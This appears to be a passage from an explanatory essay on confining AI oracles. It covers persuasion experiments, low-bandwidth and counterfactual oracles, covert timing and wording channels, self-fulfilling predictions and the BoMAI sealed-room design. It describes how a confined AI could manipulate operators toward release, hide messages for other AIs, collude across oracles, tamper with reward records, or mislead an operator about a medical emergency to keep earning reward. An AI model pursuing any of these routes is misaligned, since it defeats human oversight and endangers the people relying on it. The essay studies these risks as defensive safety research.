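In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a subject that an AI had been told to argue about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly told the chatbot to spend eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot throughout and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

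Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.6 points against the intended direction to 3.7 points toward it.

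This is partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Receiving at least one such argument also had a small estimated effect, 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert arguments were short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

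Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the unmodified one, and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both secretly and effectively by changing a chatbot's instructions alone. They add that their instructions were deliberately restrained and that training a model to persuade might be more effective.

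Many of these voters were protected because they could go for weeks without mentioning basic income. A hospital planner who consults a confined oracle about bed allocation would not have that protection, because the planner raises the subject with every question and reads the answers closely. Short asides had little effect, which is more reassuring. An oracle that slipped a sentence about the value of old people's lives into an answer about staffing would probably achieve little, at least over eight weeks.

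### From opinion to action

Confinement depends on what the operator does as well as what the operator thinks. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

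In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

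Releasing an AI is an action, so this distinction matters for choosing an operator. If it carries over, an operator who already half believes that the AI is safe may need only a push to act on that belief. Measuring whether an oracle's answers change the operator's opinions would not detect such a push. However, signing a petition and giving away part of a pound are minor acts, and a person may resist much more firmly when a mistake could be catastrophic.

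### How long the changes last

Changes in opinion fade, but not always completely. In the *Levers* experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants had also stopped giving extra to Save the Children when they were offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

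A conversation's effect on a person's confidence may matter separately from its effect on their position. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those beliefs had no detectable effect. If the same holds for rules, it would be easier for an AI to weaken an operator's confidence in the reasons for confinement than for a supervisor to strengthen it.

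Even a brief change of mind can cause a serious failure of confinement. SoundLogic's did not last, but SoundLogic released the AI before it faded. Fading protects better against gradual changes in belief, provided the operator stops talking to the AI. Few experiments have tested whether repeated conversations renew an effect before it fades. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect, but the arguments were brief and infrequent.

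### Moral judgements and values

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to studying people's values, meaning what they fundamentally care about, as opposed to their opinions about housing or basic income.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of some of the acts, while another chatbot held neutral conversations about the others. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they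 did not notice the attempt to influence them.

The results are striking, but the title claims more than the experiment measured. Someone can judge one case of favouritism less harshly without caring less about fairness. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed less consistently than the ratings of immorality. The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the comparison for strictness. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift there anyway when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but a larger experiment that also pushed people toward the extremes would be more convincing.

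Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly, with a standard questionnaire on how much people care about things like achievement, security and the welfare of others. Their 200 American participants gave written advice on other people's real dilemmas. Most first spent up to ten minutes discussing one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read fixed text written by the same models.

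Those who had a conversation moved toward personal concerns, such as achievement and status, and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the readers. The shift was close to zero by the next task, which they did without an AI, so it is better evidence that what people had in mind changed than that what they care about did. But all three models pushed people in the same direction without being asked to. A person who consults one before every decision might make every decision under that influence, even if each shift disappears within the hour.

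Researchers have measured text's effect on policy opinions very well, on low-effort actions fairly well, and on moral judgements of single cases in only one small sample. They have also measured a brief change in value priorities, but none of these experiments followed a person's values through months of regular use. A lasting change is plausible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that was designed to change values, without a chatbot, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later.

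### A trained and warned operator

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with no special reason to distrust what they read. An operator would know that the AI might be trying to manipulate them, and two experiments show how much that knowledge helps.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When the researchers also disclosed its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and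 may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

So a warning removes about half of the effect. An operator who knows only that the AI is untrusted is probably most like the people who read the general warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a disclosure may lose force as people get used to it, which is a particular concern for an operator who has seen the same warning for a year.

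Experience with an AI could protect its operator more than a notice does. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that AI was better than paid humans at persuading people toward both right and wrong answers, but that people followed it less over repeated interactions once it had proved unreliable. An operator would not get that experience from an AI that answered accurately until the one question that mattered.

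None of these experiments tested operators with professional training. The coached debaters had practised persuading people, not resisting persuasion, so their results don't show how well resistance can be taught. There is some reason to expect a trained operator to resist better than the public. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. Firmly held attitudes also seem harder to move than opinions on policy. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, much less than the 10 or more points common in the policy experiments. An operator's commitment to keep an AI confined, backed by colleagues and written procedures, might be at least as firm as loyalty to a candidate.

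Other differences favour the confined AI. These experiments report averages over hundreds or thousands of people, while confinement can fail if one operator gives in once. The models tested were also far weaker than the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, and most had no chance to get to know the person they were talking to over a long period.

Training would presumably teach operators to watch mainly for requests for release and arguments that seem designed to persuade. The participants who discussed dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini encountered neither, and the models made no recommendations. Participants' impressions of the models also did not predict whose values shifted, so a warning about persuasion would have given them little to look out for.

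## Limiting what an oracle can say and when it is rewarded

Warnings removed only about half of a chatbot's effect on opinion, so a designer has reason to look for protection that doesn't depend on the operator's resistance. Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which an oracle picks one output from a set, and at least one output in the set would eventually lead to its release and the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will send that output if it can. The designers of their low-bandwidth oracle prevent this by removing the dangerous outputs from the set, while their counterfactual oracle can still send such an output but gains nothing by doing so.

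### A short list of answers

A low-bandwidth oracle must choose each answer from a list. If the list has n entries, an answer carries at most log2 n bits, so a list of 32 answers allows 5 bits. To allow more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, and it presumably varies with the reader and the question. A list whose entries people have examined one by one is a more convincing safeguard than a length limit.

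The list defines part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. Suppose L names the 11 companies on a small stock exchange, and the operator wants to know whose shares will do best over the coming week. The oracle names one, the operator waits a week, and the oracle receives

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is its answer and r(o) is that company's rank. The best company earns it 1, the sixth best 0.5 and the worst 0.

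The reward can also depend on a person's opinion. For example, a funder deciding which research project to support could fund the one the oracle recommends and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better the recommended one seemed. This lets people ask the oracle many more questions, but a person is again judging the answers, so the oracle has a reason to recommend whatever will impress that person.

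An oracle's reward must end with each question. If it could earn reward later for the effects of earlier answers, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release. Even twenty yes-or-no answers can convey any one of about a million messages.

Using several oracles can cause the same failure. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 safe outputs, but together they have 32 × 32 = 1,024, and nobody has shown that all of these combinations are safe. If the operators can't check either half alone, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when someone reads it. Drexler later argued that such collusion is avoidable, but this design has no protection against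 it.

The operators can avoid the problem if they can check the first half before they run the second oracle. For example, engineers looking for a fault among 1,024 components could ask which of 32 cabinets contains it, test that cabinet, reward the oracle and shut it down. They would run the second oracle only after that, to ask which of the 32 components inside is faulty.

An oracle that can only choose from a short list can't make dozens of factual claims, so the restriction should remove much of what made the chatbots in the persuasion experiments effective. But a short answer can still mislead. If a charity will fund a drug after a "yes" and drop it after a "no", one bit decides whether the drug is funded. An honest oracle with mixed evidence also has no way to mention the six failed trials. The operators therefore can't judge whether L is safe from the number of bits alone, and have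 to consider what people will do after each answer.

### Messages outside the list

The figure of log2 |L| bits assumes that the oracle can communicate only through its choice of answer. Computer scientists had reason to doubt such assumptions long before anyone designed an oracle. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

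The program might write the data to a file that its owner can read, though the operating system can prevent this. It might encode the data in something it has to produce anyway, such as the bill for its services, which could carry a few bits or tens of bits. Or it could vary its computation and disk use so that another program could detect the pattern in the computer's performance. Lampson called this last route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that a timing channel conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens.

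An oracle with 32 permitted answers can convey up to 5 bits with each answer. If it can also choose which of 64 seconds to answer in, the timing can carry another 6 bits, for a total of 11. An oracle that writes prose can also convey information through its choice of wording. A report of 20 sentences, each with two equally natural phrasings, has about a million versions that all mean the same thing to the operator.

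A hidden message needs a reader who knows the code. In Lampson's example the reader was the program's owner, but an operator learns nothing from an oracle's choice of "large" over "big". Covert channels are therefore a poor way to persuade the operator and more useful for reaching another AI or a later run of the same oracle. Sarma and Hay list resetting the oracle after each question as one precaution, but this would fail if the operators gave the next run a transcript containing such a message. Lampson required a confined program to keep no information from one call to the next, and the transcript would preserve that information outside the program.

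Lampson's remedy is to let the customer determine everything the program could vary. For an oracle, the computer could hold every answer until a fixed time and print only the exact words on an approved list. Where full control is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity instead of closing it. But he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a calculated limit covers only the channels someone has thought of.

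### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle can give much longer answers, because its safety depends on when it earns reward. After it answers, a random event selects one of two outcomes. Usually, the computer shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, there is an erasure, in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system instead waits for the actual outcome in the world, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle has to choose its answer before it knows whether there will be an erasure.

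The reward must make an honest estimate the best answer. Let F be the quantity the operator asks about, such as a company's profit, and let S(F, o) be the score for answering o. Let E(F) be the expected value of F, which is the average of F's possible values weighted by their probabilities. S is a proper scoring rule if the oracle gets the highest score on average by answering E(F).

A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error. Suppose a hospital asks how many emergency patients will arrive on Friday, and the number will be either 80 or 120 with equal probability. An oracle that answers 100 is always wrong by 20 and scores −400. If it answers 80, it scores 0 half the time and −1,600 the other half, for an average of −800. The oracle gets the best average score by answering 100, the expected value, even though the actual number will never be 100.

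There are many other proper scoring rules. Any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upward throughout, gives the rule

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o),

where g′ is the slope of g. On average, this score equals the height at E(F) of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the oracle gets the highest average by choosing o = E(F).

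Let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), and its best answer follows in four steps.

1. Without an erasure, I_E is 0, so the oracle earns nothing whatever it answered.
2. Its expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected value of S(F, o) given an erasure.
3. In an erasure nobody reads o, so the answer cannot change F. The probabilities of the different values of F are the same for every o.
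4. Because S is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is E(F given erasure). The probability of an erasure multiplies the expected score of every answer equally, so it does not affect which is best.

The oracle is rewarded only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so persuading a reader to open the box can't increase its reward. It therefore has no reason to prefer a manipulative answer to an accurate one. For the same reason, operators can ask several questions at once and add the scores together.

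Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes an erasure in ordinary machine learning terms, as randomly selecting an answer for training after the system has given it. Because the system cannot predict which answers will be selected, it has no basis for behaving differently on the others. Learning this way is slow. If one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

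### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased, company number i earned 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When the public saw the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, so the company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit.

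Company 20 would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction. If the network announces 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so publishing the prediction makes it wrong.

The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Once it has learned the unpublished profits exactly, every company with a published prediction earns 30 per cent more than the network announced, so its average squared error for published predictions is about 19.

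Correcting the announcement changes the profit again. If someone publishes 7.8 instead of 6, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and if they publish 8.88, it earns about 9.53. The corrections stop only at an announcement x that equals the profit it produces:

x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so 0.4x = 4.2 and x = 10.5.

Only an announcement of 10.5 comes true. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would therefore announce 10.5, while the counterfactual oracle announces 6. The experiment confirms the calculation, but it cannot show how a capable AI would behave under the same reward, because the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone.

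### Predictions that come true because people read them

Company 20 has only one self-fulfilling prediction, and it does no obvious harm. Other situations have several, and an oracle that chooses among them is partly choosing what happens. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when a prediction can't affect its outcome. With squared error, the expected penalty is the variance of the outcome F plus the square of the gap between the answer o and the expected outcome E(F). If people read the answer, the oracle may be able to reduce both terms by giving an answer that makes the outcome more predictable and brings it closer to that answer.

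Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the prediction worries them. When the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true. We can calculate the expected squared error for each of them and for the two extreme announcements.

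| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that minimises squared error would announce that a run is certain. The announcement would be false, but it would make a run very likely and therefore easy to predict. The two honest announcements of 10 and 90 per cent have the same error, even though one probably saves the bank and the other probably ruins it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the related point that influencing the world to make it more predictable can be very dangerous even if no prediction comes exactly true.

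Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when an event has two outcomes and there is a known limit on how much the prediction can influence it, a designer can choose a rule that makes the highest-scoring answer as close to honest as they like. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which would be a poor way to train a model. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In their simulations with ordinary rules, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

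There is some evidence that people behave as these examples assume. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Its contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in the box.

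No AI was making the predictions. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds against a supposed AI that always made the same prediction for a given person and revealed it after each round. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, mainly because of the group for whom it always predicted "both boxes". Their second box was always empty, which gave them an ordinary financial reason to start taking both, so the study does not show that belief in the AI alone made the prediction come true. The result still shows that a one-bit message can change people's choices without any argument or intelligence behind it.

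Developers now train language models to forecast events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the risks that need more research, and gives the example of an AI that predicts a recession and harms the economy by worrying investors.

### Newer ways to handle self-fulfilling predictions

An operator could ask for a separate prediction for each action they might take, so that the oracle no longer has to guess their reaction. But the predictions will then influence which action they choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Suppose these are medical treatments, and the doctor always picks the one with the better prediction. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever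 happened. If the oracle is honest, the doctor picks the better treatment and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it says that the better treatment works only 20 per cent of the time, the doctor picks the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56.

Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each on its accuracy minus the other's. Making the outcome easier to predict then helps both equally, so neither gains from it. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way did not learn to steer the choice, and the method also removed steering that other models had already learned. The main proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. Two real systems would know different things, a case Hudson has tested only in the simulation.

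Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual answers because they describe a world where nobody reads them, and anyone who reads one is no longer in that world. This matters little when predicting tomorrow's weather but a great deal when predicting a bank run. He accepts that answers will influence people, since that is why people ask for them, and tries to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers.

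In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. If an oracle announced 10, 80 or 90 per cent, that figure would become correct because investors and staff would respond to it. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. It reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of that set. If the answer has to be an interval, it often runs from what would happen with no answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated corrections lead to. This assumes that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing the values within it. For company 20, the interval would run from 6 to 10.5.

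In Heitzig's worked version of the founder's case, her start-up has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set includes 10 per cent but neither 80 nor 90, so it leaves out the success she might have achieved with more confidence. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value gives a range from 10 to 90 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use to her. These rules stop the oracle from choosing her future, but the designer must still choose between them. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, and nobody can check those estimates against what happens.

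*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that avoids the problem. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers never reward it or select between versions of it based on what happens after people read its answers. It can still predict the effects of each answer it might give. If each of several answers would come true if given, separate software chooses among them by written criteria that people can inspect. In the bank example, a rule to choose the least harmful answer would select 10 per cent.

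This openness is a clear advantage, because people can dispute a written rule but may never notice a preference hidden in a trained model. Bengio and colleagues also prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training does not favour them by accident. The result depends mostly on those conditions, and the paper sets requirements for the system but does not give a complete method for building it. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

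### Questions that nobody can score

A counterfactual oracle's reward depends on an automatic system that can find the right answer when nobody has read the oracle's answer. "Will this treatment work?" is a suitable question only if doctors will test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased. That is a reasonable assumption for a drug trial they already planned, but not for a risky operation they would attempt only on the oracle's advice.

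Repeating a question can also make the design fail. After an erasure the operators have no answer, so they may want to ask a second oracle. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. If the operators always ask another copy after an erasure and usually read its answer, each copy is rewarded in a world where people have seen another copy's prediction. The consistent answer for company 20 becomes 10.5, which is again a self-fulfilling prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore tell operators not to ask again. One organisation can follow that rule, but a commenter on Wei Dai's essay points out that several organisations might run their own oracles with separate random draws. An erasure at one would not stop the others from publishing, so the oracles could learn from one another's influence.

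The automatic scorer is another weak point. In the same discussion, the researcher Alex Turner objected that it is a physical system, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Wei Dai at first thought that simply comparing a stored answer with the result would prevent this, but later became less sure. A model that optimises for accuracy behaves the same as one that optimises for a high recorded score until the second finds a way to change the record. The derivation shows only what the reward favours, and training might unintentionally produce a model that pursues something else, such as reward in later episodes.

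Neither design suits open-ended moral or strategic advice. No later event will reveal whether the charity should care about fish, so an automatic system has nothing to compare the answer with. A strategy does have results, but nobody sees what the rejected strategies would have achieved. A low-bandwidth oracle could choose from a list of recommendations and earn reward if the operator later approves of the result. But she would have read the recommendation before judging the result, so the oracle could gain by changing what she approves of. Cohen and colleagues' sealed room also lets the operator read an answer before scoring it, but it relies on a different safeguard.

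A partial solution is to ask the oracle what people would conclude by themselves. The oracle could predict the verdict of an ethics panel that had a month to discuss the question. In an erasure, the panel would actually meet, without seeing the prediction, and its verdict would determine the score. Wei Dai describes a similar proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a system predicts what a person would have told it to do if asked. This could give an operator careful human judgement much faster, but the oracle would have no reason to go beyond that judgement or correct the panel's mistakes. The answers could still change the person who reads them. A hospital planner who saw every week how the panel would rank his patients might gradually adopt its priorities, even though the oracle had nothing to gain from the change.

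## An AI sealed in a room with its operator

A counterfactual oracle can only answer questions that an automatic system can later score. No such system can score a research plan or a moral argument, so a person has to read and judge it. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues published Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design in which a person judges the answers while the AI is running. The operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, and the AI tries to collect as much reward as it can before the door opens. The AI still has a reason to influence what the operator types, but it should have no reason to influence anything outside the room.

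### The room and the door

At each step of an episode, the AI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward from 0 to 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and the AI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. The door locks again when an operator comes in and starts the next episode.

Safety depends on keeping information from leaving the room during an episode. The operator's presence is not a safety measure, and an automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum and a second concrete shell, with a metal cage to block radio signals. The computer sits in the wall of the inner shell, where the operator can see the screen but cannot touch the machine.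 The operator types by interrupting laser beams.

If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining, and they think the cost is well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the supports holding up the glass box. They would dampen it and then hide what remains under random noise. They also considered whether an operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

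### Why events outside earn nothing

The safety argument has four steps.

1. The AI chooses its texts to maximise the total reward of the current episode.
2. Those texts can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to leave the room first.
3. By the time the door opens, the computer has recorded every reward for the episode.
4. Nothing that happens outside can therefore increase the total that the AI is maximising.

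An ordinary reward-maximising agent that expects to earn reward for years could gain by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and then getting rid of anyone who might interfere. BoMAI, by contrast, would lose the rest of the episode's reward if it persuaded the operator to leave the room and build it a second computer, and the second computer could not recover any of that reward.

This gives the AI a reason to keep the operator in the room, which can itself cause harm. In the comments on Michael Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is "yes", the AI does better by saying "no", because a "yes" would make the operator leave. Wei Dai suggested basing the AI's reward on a single score for the whole episode, so that the AI would gain nothing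 from a longer stay. Cohen agreed that the design allows a single score.

### Two beliefs that fit the same evidence

The four steps describe the real room, but the AI acts on its learned model of the room, which could be wrong. BoMAI begins with an enormous collection of world-models. Each is a program that takes the history so far and the AI's next text, and outputs probabilities for the operator's next reply and reward. The AI gives each world-model a starting probability, called its prior weight, and updates it after each step. At the start of an episode, the AI picks the most probable world-model and chooses the plan that would earn the most reward if that model were true.

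In one of these models, the reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. The two numbers are the same unless someone changes the rewards stored on the memory chip, which could happen after the episode.

Suppose honest work would earn 0.8 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 80. The AI could instead spend 50 steps on honest work and then trick the operator into leaving and starting a process that later sets all 100 stored rewards to 1. The typed-reward model predicts 40 for this plan, because the last 50 steps earn nothing. The stored-reward model predicts 100. An AI that believed the stored-reward model would therefore try to influence the outside world, even though the room worked as designed.

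The AI's choice between these two models depends on their prior weights, because honest episodes don't favor either one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If nobody tampers with the memory, both models give the same probabilities, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are the same after a million episodes as they were at the start.

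In the discussion of an early version, Paul Christiano asked whether a long-run guarantee needed any special device to deal with this. He argued that a wrong model loses probability whenever the AI acts on it and the result contradicts it, so it can mislead the AI only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not depend on the AI behaving dangerously in the meantime. His reason is good, because a single successful attempt to tamper with the outside world could be a disaster.

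### Charging for memory

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to give a lower prior weight to world-models that need a lot of memory during an episode. They represent each model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. While an episode is running, the machine can use only a short working tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes it can also use a tape of unlimited length. The prior weight of a world-model ν is

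w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1.

A model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight if β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth if β is 0.1.

Before the stored-reward model can produce the current episode's rewards, it has to predict what the operator will do after leaving and how that will affect the computer, all within the short tape. The typed-reward model needs to track only the room. It can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory is not limited. Because the room is sealed, this doesn't make its predictions less accurate. An AI that plans as though the outside world were frozen will predict no benefit from trying to change it.

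The first of several attempts at this prior penalised computing time instead of memory. Christiano pointed out that a short program could calculate the predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance and store them in a table, so the penalty would have no effect until the AI had gone through an astronomical number of episodes. Cohen accepted the point and changed the prior. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) later refined it by also penalising the number of internal states S that a machine has. It replaces ℓ with ℓ + log2 S, because doubling the number of states gives a machine as much extra memory as one more cell.

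### Exploration, reward and benignity

The theorems rest on an assumption called prior support. The AI's collection of world-models must include the true one, μ, with a prior weight above zero. Its guesses about how a human mentor behaves must also include the mentor's real behaviour.

The mentor is a second person, separate from the operator, who takes over in some episodes and chooses what the AI prints. This is how the AI explores. An agent that explored by itself would be dangerous, because it might try killing everyone just to check whether that happened to earn reward, as Cohen explained in the forum discussion. The probability that the mentor takes over in episode i is

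p_i = min(1, η × IG_i),

where IG_i is the amount of information the AI expects to gain from watching the mentor, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The result on exploration is that

E[p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + …] < ∞.

The squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum because the AI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. This condition allows a probability of 1/i in episode i, which would give the mentor control of about 14 of the first million episodes, but rules out 1/√i, which would give the mentor about 2,000. However, the proof's upper limit on the sum is inversely proportional to the prior weights of the true world-model and the mentor's real behaviour. Both weights could be tiny, so the limit could be extremely large.

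For the result on human-level reward, let V_AI(i) be the total reward the AI can expect in episode i, and V_mentor(i) the total if the mentor took over. With probability 1,

lim inf (i → ∞) [V_AI(i) − V_mentor(i)] ≥ 0.

This means that for any margin, however small, the AI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only a finite number of episodes. If the mentor would always average 70 points, the AI's expected total will eventually stay above 69. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it would rise far above human level, because the AI learns nearly everything its observations could teach it. But the theorem is about reward, and an operator may give a high reward to a bad answer.

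The safety result uses the word "benign" in a technical sense. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the AI's texts in that episode caused. The typed-reward model is benign and the stored-reward model is not. Let ν_i be the model the AI uses in episode i. Then

lim (β → 0) P(there is an episode i₀ such that ν_i is benign for every i > i₀) = 1.

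So by making β small enough, the designers can bring the probability that the AI eventually settles on benign models for good as close to 1 as they like. The proof also needs the space requirements assumption: any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough uses more memory during an episode than μ does. In symbols, Space(ν) > Space(μ) for every such ν. The rest of the argument is short:

1. The AI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as anyone could require about the results of the AI's own behaviour.
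2. If β is small enough, the chosen model will very probably, from some episode on, use no more memory than μ.
3. By the space requirements assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than μ must be benign.

Wei Dai objected to calling the AI "benign" because it could still manipulate the operator's mind to get the highest reward. Cohen changed the word in the title to "unambitious", which more accurately describes what he and his colleagues proved.

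### Does a bigger world need more memory?

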